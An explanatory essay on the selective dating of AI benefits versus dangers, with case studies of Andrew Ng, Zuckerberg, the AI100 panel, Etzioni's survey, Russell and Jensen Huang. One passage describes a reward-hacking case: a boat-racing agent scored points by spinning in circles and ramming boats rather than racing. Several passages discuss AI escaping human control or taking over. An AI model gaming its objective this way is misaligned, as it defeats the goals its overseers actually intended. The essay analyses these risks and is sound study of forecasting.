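# Selective use of AI timelines when weighing benefits against risks

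## What it means to date a benefit and a danger

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability or have a stated effect on the world. Governments, companies and researchers argue over these forecasts because many choices depend on them, such as how fast to build new systems or whether a doctoral student should start a project that takes ten years to produce useful results. Most of the argument is about one date, the year when AI matches or surpasses people. But people who talk about AI in public tend to date at least two things, a benefit they hope for and a danger they fear, and the two dates can be far apart.

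A speaker might say that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, but that AI slipping out of human control is a problem for the next century. Either claim might be right, but they are odd together. A machine that finds cures the world's biologists have missed would be very capable, so the speaker needs to explain why it would be so capable at medicine and so harmless otherwise. There may well be a good explanation, but the speaker may also just want the cures and prefer not to think about the danger. Some people do the reverse, predicting a catastrophe in three years while treating the cures as a fantasy.

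### Capability dates, impact dates and the lag between them

Using one date for two events causes a lot of confusion. A capability date is the year when an AI system can first do a given thing. An impact date is the year when people feel the good or bad effect. The time between the two is the lag. If an AI system can first design a working drug for Alzheimer's disease in 2029, and patients first take the drug in 2037, the lag is eight years. Much of a lag like that has little to do with computers. In the United States, a new drug often takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026).

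A hazard, meaning a way AI could cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control, also has two dates, the year when the harm becomes possible and the year when it happens. A system that could walk an amateur through making a dangerous virus might exist for years before anyone tries to use it that way, and perhaps nobody ever will. The question "when will AI be dangerous?" can refer to either date, and speakers switch between the two.

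Forecasters give very different dates depending on the event they have in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. So one person can forecast human-level AI by 2030, another can forecast no large effect on jobs before 2045, and both can be right. The study cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment takes time, but employers seem unlikely to wait 69 years to use machines that outperform their workers, so some of the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of a single definition can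 move the answers by ten to 15 years.

Inexperience can also cause a lag, separate from any caused by regulators. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares a newly built superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It would lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior posts require, and some of that experience takes calendar time to get. Ord puts the extra delay at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

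### Why a timeline is a spread and not a year

Ord has also written the fullest argument against naming a single year. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord (2026) argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability over a wide range of years.

Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher regarded as a leading believer in short timelines. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for a somewhat different threshold, has a median of 2038,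 and its middle 80% runs from three to a hundred years away.

Reducing a curve like that to one number can mislead readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving within a few years, and many media outlets reported the year in the title as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. They have since updated their views again in response to new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Other people can check this forecast because it specifies an ability, a probability and a date.

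A wide spread also lets someone be selective without saying anything false. A speaker who accepts Kokotajlo's earlier curve could tell patients that expert-level AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and tell regulators that it might not arrive until after 2050. Both statements fit the curve, but the speaker has quoted its early end for the benefit and its late end for the danger.

Ord warns against something similar when he writes that uncertainty "isn't an excuse" to believe whichever timeline one likes so long as some expert finds it credible. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it may stay quiet.

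### Four ways to combine the dates

With one date for benefits and one for dangers, there are four combinations, and each commits the speaker to something.

| Benefits | Dangers | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | Late | The benefits need less capability than the dangers do, or something holds the dangers back |
| Late | Soon | The benefits have long lags, or the dangers need less capability |
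| Soon | Soon | Progress is fast and the lags are short on both sides |
| Late | Late | Progress is slow, or slow adoption delays both |

Someone can give AI's benefits and dangers the same date and still not be fair-minded. An executive who says both will come soon makes the product sound powerful for good and for harm, and saying both will come later may suit a person who dislikes upheaval. But matching dates need less explanation than different ones. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Because his definition requires both, the power to do great harm and the scientific speed-up come in the same year.

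### The consistency rule

Whether a benefit can come soon and a danger late depends on whether they share a capability, meaning an ability that the benefit requires and that would also be enough to create the danger. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI able to identify vulnerabilities could help both a computer system's defenders and its attackers.

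Biology may be another example, and companies that sell the benefit acknowledge it. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described models that could speed up drug discovery and design better vaccines, and traced the risk of misuse to the same capabilities. A year later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* repeated the point, after the company had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research.

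When a benefit and a hazard come from the same capability, the chance that the hazard is possible by a given year is at least as high as the chance that the benefit has arrived by that year. The benefit cannot arrive without the capability, and once the capability exists, the hazard is possible.

The lag makes the rule stricter. Say that a speaker gives a 60% chance of cures by 2036, and accepts that a cure takes at least six years to get from a capable system to patients. Picture a hundred equally likely futures. In 60 of them the cures have arrived by 2036, and in every one of those 60 the capability must have existed by 2030. There may be further futures in which the capability existed by 2030 and the cures failed or came late, so 60 is a minimum. In symbols, with P for probability:

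P(hazard possible by 2030) ≥ P(capability exists by 2030) ≥ P(cures have arrived by 2036) = 60%

The speaker who expects cures in 2036 has therefore implied, intentionally or not, that the hazard will more likely than not arrive by 2030. If six years is only an average lag, the probability for 2030 can be lower than 60%, because some cures would arrive sooner, but the probability for 2036 can't.

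Longer lags make the speaker's position harder to defend. If the lag is at least 12 years, a 60% chance of cures by 2036 would mean a 60% chance that the capability already existed in 2024. Few people would say that, so anyone who expects the cures by 2036 must think that AI will greatly shorten the usual path, or that the cures need less from AI than the slogan implies.

The rule also applies in reverse, to people who expect the danger first. If a hazard requires a capability that would also be enough for a benefit, then the benefit is at least as likely to be possible by a given year as the harm is to have happened by then. This makes it hard to believe both that AI will soon outwit all of humanity and that it will never be much use to oncologists. Patients could still wait a decade for a treatment after it becomes possible.

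### Two ways out

A speaker who wants cures soon and danger late can escape the rule in two ways.

Someone who expects the benefit well before the danger can deny that both require the same capability, because the benefit may come from a narrower system. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been useful to biologists but cannot make plans or act in the world. If cures come from tools like that, their timing is little evidence of when AI might escape human control. This position is respectable, but it can commit the speaker to a strong claim about narrow systems. If the speaker gives a 60% chance of cures by 2036 and only a 5% chance that the hazard is possible by then, 60 out of 100 possible futures have cures, and at most five of those can contain a system capable of the harm. In the other 55 or more, which is over nine in ten, the cures must have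 come from systems too limited to be dangerous. People who talk about AI replacing whole teams of scientists usually have more general systems in mind.

A speaker can also accept that the capability will exist but say that people will keep it safe. This position is coherent too. If the capability has a 60% chance of existing and safeguards leave a 1% chance of catastrophe once it does, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6%. But this replaces the claim that the danger is a century away with the claim that it will be here by 2030 and safeguards will hold. The evidence for safeguards holding comes from testing them and has little to do with technology forecasts. The safeguards must also be ready by the time the capability exists, and they must keep working. A 1% chance of failure each year gives about an 18% chance of at least one failure over 20 years.

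The required standard may be very high. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke considered even 99% accuracy insufficient for biological misuse and said the company needed something "like, near perfection". That is an honest way to put the claim, but it is much harder to say to investors than "not for a long time".

### Good reasons for different dates

Benefits and dangers may still warrant different dates, because the capabilities behind them may differ. In the same interview with Wiblin, Ord lists as a common mistake the assumption that AI's abilities will all arrive together. Models improved quickly at mathematics and coding, he says, because in training they could attempt a problem, check the answer and try again many times. An AI learning to run a profitable café that way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. By that logic, AI might learn to break into computers,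 where an attempt either works or doesn't, well before it learns to judge what a drug will do in a human body over ten years.

Benefits and dangers also differ in how long they take to arrive once AI makes them possible. A cure has to go through trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing, while an attacker needs no approval. The number of people who must act differs too. AI makes a country richer only once a great many firms have adopted it, whereas a single group could release a virus. Both differences are good reasons for separate dates, and they usually bring the danger forward relative to the benefit. They therefore support the person who says "danger soon, cures late" but not the speaker who predicts a cancer cure in ten years. But some hazards also need wide adoption, such as a slow loss of human control as institutions hand over one decision after another, and a benefit that arrives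 as software could come sooner than those.

The clearest reason to expect a harm to come late is that societies can defend against it. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, patch software and stockpile vaccines, and a hazard that has been possible for years may never lead to a disaster. But defences take time to build. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures that trail behind fast-changing capabilities, and says the success of society's protections depends on how long it takes malicious or careless people to get hold of a dangerous capability after a laboratory tells governments about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that institutions may not respond faster as AI speeds up, although better defensive tools and a sudden rise in political attention could help them. A speaker who relies on defences to keep the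 danger late therefore has a reason to hope for slow progress, because the earlier the cures are supposed to come, the less time there is to build those defences.

### What a motive can and cannot show

When a speaker's two dates differ and none of these reasons appears, an obvious suspicion is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of psychological research, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and search their memory for facts and rules that support it. Someone hoping to do well at university, for example, may recall past successes more readily than failures.

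Kunda thought that people who want to believe something try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and often give up the belief if they can't. They don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. On her account, the difficulty of finding a decent argument is what limits wishful belief. AI timelines therefore seem prone to it, because when the credible range runs from next year to the second half of the century, people can find a decent argument for nearly any date.

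Still, a motive does not make a belief false. The head of an AI company has a financial stake in cures coming soon, but they may come soon anyway. A campaigner whose organisation raises funds by warning of disaster may be right about the disaster. Motives are also hard to establish from outside. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the experiments then available without appealing to wishes. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. A biologist who has watched AI speed up laboratory work, and has never read a paper on losing control of AI, could give lopsided dates for benefits and dangers for that reason alone.

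It is also too easy to accuse someone of motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people weigh evidence, pointed out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to it, and that the idea stops being humbling once we see it only in people who disagree with us. It is more useful to look at the dates and the reasons the speaker gives for them.

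### Five questions for each case

1. **What capability does each date assume?** "Curing cancer" and "losing control" are outcomes. The speaker should be able to say what a machine would have to do to bring about each one, and whether one machine could do both.

2. **What lag does the speaker allow?** Some people count the benefit from the day a model designs a molecule and the danger from the day a catastrophe is complete, which makes the first look close and the second remote even if both depend on one capability date.

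3. **Does the speaker give a probability by a year?** "Ages away" can never turn out wrong. "Less than 5% before 2040" can, and anyone can set it beside the same person's figure for the cures.

4. **Does the same evidence move both dates?** Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecast mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself. In the same post they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe. Other people greet each new result as a sign that cures are closer and leave their date for the danger where it was.

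5. **Would the speaker accept the reasoning with benefit and danger swapped?** A person who dismisses loss of control because nobody knows how to build such a machine should be just as doubtful about cures that depend on it. If a rising trend line is good enough evidence for the medicine, it should be good enough for the hazard that needs the same ability.

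## "Overpopulation on Mars": the argument that the danger is too far off, 2015 to 2019

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much smarter than people could cause disaster. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many AI researchers thought this worry was silly. They had spent years getting software to recognise speech or steer a car, and they often replied that a machine able to threaten humanity was too far off to be worth anyone's time. Some of them also promised that AI would soon transform medicine, transport and most of the economy.

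### Andrew Ng's two forecasts

The best-known version of the reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. It probably first appeared in print in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's notice of the interview, under the same title, is dated 27 February 2015. Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overcrowding might then kill many of them, but nobody could do anything productive about it in 2015. He said he didn't know whether evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

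Ng later shortened the line. At a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). The short version is catchier but loses part of the argument. In 2015 Ng had mostly said that he couldn't see how to do useful work on the problem, which is a different claim from saying the problem is remote.

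A year later Ng used the Mars line again at Stanford's business school, in a talk that Lynch (2017) wrote up on 11 March. He also compared AI to electricity, which had transformed almost everything a century earlier, and said he had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI wouldn't transform "in the next several years". Ng therefore put the benefits a few years away and the danger centuries away in the same talk.

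The only harm Ng put in the distant future was evil AI. He told both audiences that AI would take people's jobs, and at Stanford he complained that talk of killer robots was covering up this more serious issue. He wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study. Software that does a clerk's work saves the employer money and threatens the clerk's job at about the same time, and Ng put both effects on the same timeline.

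### Zuckerberg, Musk and the end of disease

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation" and asked them to regulate it before it did harm. During a live video on 23 July, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, about Musk's fears. International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes his answer at length. Zuckerberg said AI was already helping doctors to diagnose disease and choose drugs, and might eliminate car accidents. He said anyone arguing against AI was therefore arguing against "safer cars that aren't going to have accidents" and against better diagnosis.

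Zuckerberg said AI would bring many improvements to people's lives in "the next five to 10 years", or between 2022 and 2027 (Axios, 2017). Fox News reported that his examples were diagnosis and self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about AI's promise for healthcare and cars, and mentioned a Facebook paper that had just won an award. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read this post as a reply to Musk's insult.

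Zuckerberg gave no date for the danger in any of these remarks, so readers cannot compare it with the date he gave for the benefits. He agreed that people should be careful about what they build, but objected to slowing the work down. According to Metz's summary in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Zuckerberg thought that panic so early in AI's development could threaten the benefits, which implies that the danger is some way off.

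Zuckerberg had made a much bigger promise the year before. On 21 September 2016, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced that their philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, would support research to cure, prevent or manage all diseases (Zuckerberg, 2016, *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*). His speech, *Can We Cure All Diseases in Our Children's Lifetime?*, was fairly cautious for such a large aim. He set the deadline at the end of the century and said that people would still fall ill, but doctors would always be able to treat the illness or at least make it harmless. AI software for reading brain scans and cancer genomes was only one of several proposed tools, alongside a chip for diagnosing infections and maps of the body's cells. He expected the first tools to take years, and the cures to take years more.

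That statement of a lag is unusually clear, which makes it hard to accuse him of using timelines selectively. Someone who expects disease to end by 2100 and thinks superintelligence is many decades away has given both roughly the same date.

### "Probably even possible"

In September 2016, a group of prominent researchers went further than Ng, who had placed the danger centuries away. They were the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks experts to assess the field every five years. The panel's 17 members included Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The project's standing committee asked them to describe how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, excluding military uses.

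The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's panel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that, unlike in films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". A film-style race of robots is easier to rule out than superhuman machines in general, though people often remember the claim as covering all such machines. In the more careful executive summary, the panel found no "imminent threat to humankind" and thought that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future".

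The panel gave timeframes for AI's benefits. Its members expected self-driving vehicles to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete within 15 years, and they thought AI could improve the health of millions of people in the coming years. They also worried that a fearful public would slow the field down or drive it underground, which gave them a motive for playing down the threat. But they also had a reason that anyone could check at the time, which was that every system they had looked at did one kind of task and had taken years of specialised work to build. This is quite good evidence for "not by 2030" but very weak evidence for "probably not possible".

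### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Etzioni had meanwhile tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people honoured for long records of important work in the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 Fellows replied, or 41%.

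| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had never asked respondents whether superintelligent AI was a threat. He had asked when they expected it, and had then treated anything over 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and therefore no threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and picked "more than 25 years", yet he was very worried.

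Bostrom had asked the question directly in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The two surveys agreed fairly well on timing, and Bostrom personally thought the experts' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

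The survey's answer options were also too broad. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 4000, so Ng and Russell could both have chosen it despite their disagreement, and the results couldn't show which of them the experts agreed with.

Dafoe and Russell also gave an example of an expert who was confident and wrong. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, and experts also predict advances that then don't happen. Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an insult aimed at Bostrom, maintained that data were needed, and wrote that "time will tell".

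### Russell's answer, step by step

Russell made the full case in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He dealt with several weaker arguments and then turned to the AI100 panel. He could not remember serious AI researchers ever before claiming in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and the panel had given no evidence for the claim. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, with researchers who felt under attack defending their field by predicting that it would fail.

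Russell argues that even if superhuman AI is a long way off, the right time to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act. Work would have to start by 2059 if deflecting the asteroid took ten years, and by 2019 if it took 50. Since nobody knows in advance how long it will take, the sensible course is to begin at once.

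Russell thought Ng's comparison also failed because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. In his version of the analogy, people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

He also turned round the argument, made by both Zuckerberg and Etzioni, that talk of danger ignores the benefits. Without the benefits nobody would build the technology, and without safety the benefits may never come. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 the growth of nuclear power collapsed. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before the accident. (Cost probably had something to do with that as well.)

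### Does the answer work?

Russell's charge that the field was betting against itself applies only to people who hold both of the conflicting beliefs. Many of the researchers trying to build general intelligence thought they would succeed. Metz describes a meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where a panel of nine, including Musk, was asked whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no as a joke. The AI100 panel, on the other hand, was describing specialised tools and the benefits it expected from them. The field looks inconsistent mostly because it contained both groups.

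The asteroid argument is that a danger's distance doesn't excuse delay, even if the distant date is right. It also applies when the date is only a guess. Suppose preparation takes 20 years, and someone gives a 5% chance of a dangerous system within 20 years and a 12% chance within 30. Starting today leaves a 5% chance of being caught unready, and waiting a decade raises that to 12%, even if the same person's median date is a century away. Waiting is harmless only if the chance of danger in those ten extra years is close to zero. Ng could have claimed that it was, but he had said he didn't know whether the danger was hundreds or thousands of years off, and someone that unsure about the date should probably not be certain that it isn't 40 years off.

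Ng's original point about productive work is stronger. Astronomers preparing for an asteroid know what an asteroid is, but in 2015 Ng thought that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If he was right, much of the safety work done on the software of the day would have been wasted. Russell would reply that the main fault was already visible, because engineers were giving machines fixed goals that left out things people care about. There was some evidence for this by 2018. Metz reports that OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Researchers could study failures like this before anyone built a superintelligence.

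Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, agreed that the danger was distant but opposed waiting to prepare for it. He told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, that the threat had not arrived, and that "we need to use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare".

The best defence against the charge that Ng's two dates contradict each other is that they concern different machines. His examples of useful AI were search engines, speech recognition and self-driving cars, and he told the Stanford audience that companies had to customise AI for each business. A speech recogniser cannot take over the world, so the consistency rule does not apply here. People could also check Ng's reason for thinking general AI was remote. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people,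 which suggested to him that people learn in a very different way. The weak part of his argument was the number of years, because the narrowness of today's systems shows that the danger isn't here yet but gives almost no evidence about whether it is 30 years away or 3,000.

### Preparing too early

Etzioni later proposed waiting for "canaries", warning signs that would show when human-level AI was near. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, that this only works if there is ample time between the warning and the arrival of human-level AI. It also requires people to react to the warning. Sarma and colleagues note in their April 2026 review of forecasting that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

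The same review contains the current form of Russell's argument, which is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it takes until 2050, governments that prepared will have paid early for testing laboratories and trained staff that are useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems or to speeding up useful applications. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, make it harder to release open models, and may hold back AI tools that defend against attacks. Some of the loss can't be counted, because it consists of inventions that people never tried to make. If a possible catastrophe is bad enough, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of spending.

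These objections apply much more to restrictions than to research. The asteroid argument supports starting work on a solution, but it doesn't justify banning rockets in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want governments to build expertise and testing whatever the timeline, and they think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only for people who expect short timelines. For dangerous capabilities, though, they would plan for the earlier plausible dates, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing programme too soon.

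### The dates at the end of 2026

Several of the benefits have come more slowly than their promoters expected. Nine years after Ng's Stanford talk, Sarma and colleagues found that AI was making some workers more productive but that the effect did not yet show in economy-wide statistics. The date by which the AI100 panel expected cities to be free of traffic jams is about four years away. Zuckerberg's ten-year period ends in July 2027. His disease project has more than 70 years to go, and Biohub, the research organisation he backs, has since committed $500 million to data for AI models of the human cell.

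Forecasts for general AI have moved the other way. According to Sarma and colleagues, central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. None of Etzioni's 80 respondents expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right. Only six chose the period from then until 2041, which includes Toby Ord's median of 2038. Lifland and colleagues now think AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work could well arrive before 2028. These forecasts use somewhat different thresholds and may also be wrong. Still, few people who publish probabilities defend "hundreds of years". The third AI100 panel, reporting in November 2026, found a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance", in the words of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

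In September 2026 Ng was still calling the extinction warnings science fiction, and he described them as a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). The same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world at zero (International Business Times UK, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World*, 2026). Ng may have good reasons for his view, but the narrowness of the technology can no longer be one of them. In 2015 a search engine could not drive a car and a speech recogniser could not write software, but companies now sell single models that write programs, translate and help with scientific research.

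## Jensen Huang in 2026: general intelligence achieved, danger ages away

In 2015 Andrew Ng could argue that the danger was distant by pointing out how narrow AI was. Jensen Huang can't make that argument, because he says general AI has already arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the AI boom and has become the world's most valuable company. In many talks and interviews in 2026, he predicted that AI's medical benefits would arrive within a few years, but he described the kind of AI that people fear as very far away and gave no year for it.

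### What he said, from January to October

In an interview released on 8 January by the technology podcast No Priors, the hosts raised the idea that one giant model might end up doing everything. Huang replied, "I guess someday we will have God AI," and put that day "probably on biblical scales, you know, I think galactic scales", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. In the transcript, No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026), he defined God AI as one that would understand human language and the languages of genomes, molecules, proteins, amino acids and physics, "all supremely well". He saw no researcher with any reasonable ability to build it. He was "fairly certain" that it wouldn't arrive next week and said it wouldn't arrive next year either, so companies and countries should use ordinary AI in the meantime.

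Later in the episode, the hosts asked what he expected from 2026, and he predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for digital biology, in which models would go from understanding proteins to generating them. He expected robots to take jobs that employers can't fill, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if the cost of generating AI output fell by a factor of a billion in ten years. On 12 January he appeared with David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, to discuss a joint laboratory on which their companies plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years. MedCity News' *Nvidia CEO to Lilly CEO* (2026) quotes him comparing traditional drug discovery to "wandering around the forest looking for truffles".

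On the All-In podcast in March, Huang said AI would probably learn to represent and understand the basic components of biology within two to five years, according to ChainCatcher's *Huang Renxun's latest podcast transcript* (2026). He was very confident that this would have a huge effect on healthcare within five years.

The same month, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman admitted that this was perhaps a ridiculous definition of AGI, and offered a choice of five, ten, 15 or 20 years. Huang answered, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then narrowed the claim, pointing out that Fridman had said a billion "and you didn't say forever". An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might write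 a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents, and the business might fold soon afterwards. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

Huang also told Fridman that the number of people able to write software had just gone from 30 million to probably a billion, because people can now get a program by describing it. Parameter reports that he could see Nvidia's revenue reaching $3 trillion in the coming years, up from $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year. He called the end of disease "a reasonable thing to expect" and said that understanding "the biological machine" would take "five years probably".

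On 6 September Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted this as his third such declaration. This time he didn't mention the billion-dollar company. Later that month CBS interviewed him about the warnings of human extinction then in the news. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, quoted him as saying of 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that in Berlin in October he called the warnings "made up" and "cheap".

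| What Huang expects | Date he gave |
|---|---|
| AGI, as Fridman defined it | Now |
| A billion people able to write software | Now, probably |
| AI that understands the basic parts of biology | Two to five years |
| A huge effect of digital biology on healthcare | Within five years |
| AI output a billion times cheaper | Ten years |
| Nvidia revenue of $3 trillion | No year |
| The end of disease | Apparently within his lifetime |
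| "God AI" | "Biblical" or "galactic" scales |
| The end of the world by 2030 | 0% chance |

### Cures without "god AI"

Huang's definition of god AI overlaps a good deal with his medical forecasts. Four of the six languages on his list are those of genomes, molecules, proteins and amino acids, and an AI that understood "the biological machine" would presumably know all four. AI already handles the fifth, human language, well. If AI understands biology by 2031, a wait on biblical scales has to come from the sixth, physics, or from the requirement that a single system do everything supremely well. Building such a system may be an enormous further step, but Huang didn't explain why.

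Huang's medical forecasts don't strictly need the god AI he considers ages away, so he isn't contradicting himself. On the same podcast, he described AI as a system of many models and predicted that AI companies would specialise, because a model no longer has to be good at everything to be valuable. Cures could come from a collection of narrow tools like AlphaFold, none of them close to god AI.

That answer only covers a machine that takes over. Someone who wants to poison people doesn't need god AI, but a model that generates working proteins to order could help, because some of the deadliest toxins are proteins. OpenAI acknowledges in its biology papers that the risk of misuse comes from the same abilities that speed up drug discovery. Huang told No Priors that the first part of a product's safety is that it performs as advertised, and that a car is safe first because it works, and only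 later because nobody uses it as a missile. But a protein generator would be useful to a poisoner precisely because it performs as advertised. If his forecast for biology is right, this hazard will probably become possible by about 2031, along with the benefits, whether or not god AI has arrived.

Huang also said god AI would be smart enough to work around any policy, so if people took the idea seriously "we ought to just all stop everything", and there would be no point in having governments. He meant this to show that the idea was too extreme to be useful. But his advice to carry on as normal therefore depends heavily on god AI being far off, the forecast for which he gave the least support.

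### A very small AGI

Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that few AI researchers accept the definition of AGI that Fridman offered. One group, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Researchers at Google DeepMind would test a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition, and want it to match the median person on all of them.

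Huang's standard is easier to meet than either of these, and easier than Fridman's. Fridman asked about a system that could find customers, manage a team and run a business, but Huang described an app that succeeds by luck. If millions of agents each launch an app, one app may become a craze, but that would be little evidence of any agent's ability. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that until somebody sees an AI build a billion-dollar business, the claim is "a hypothetical".

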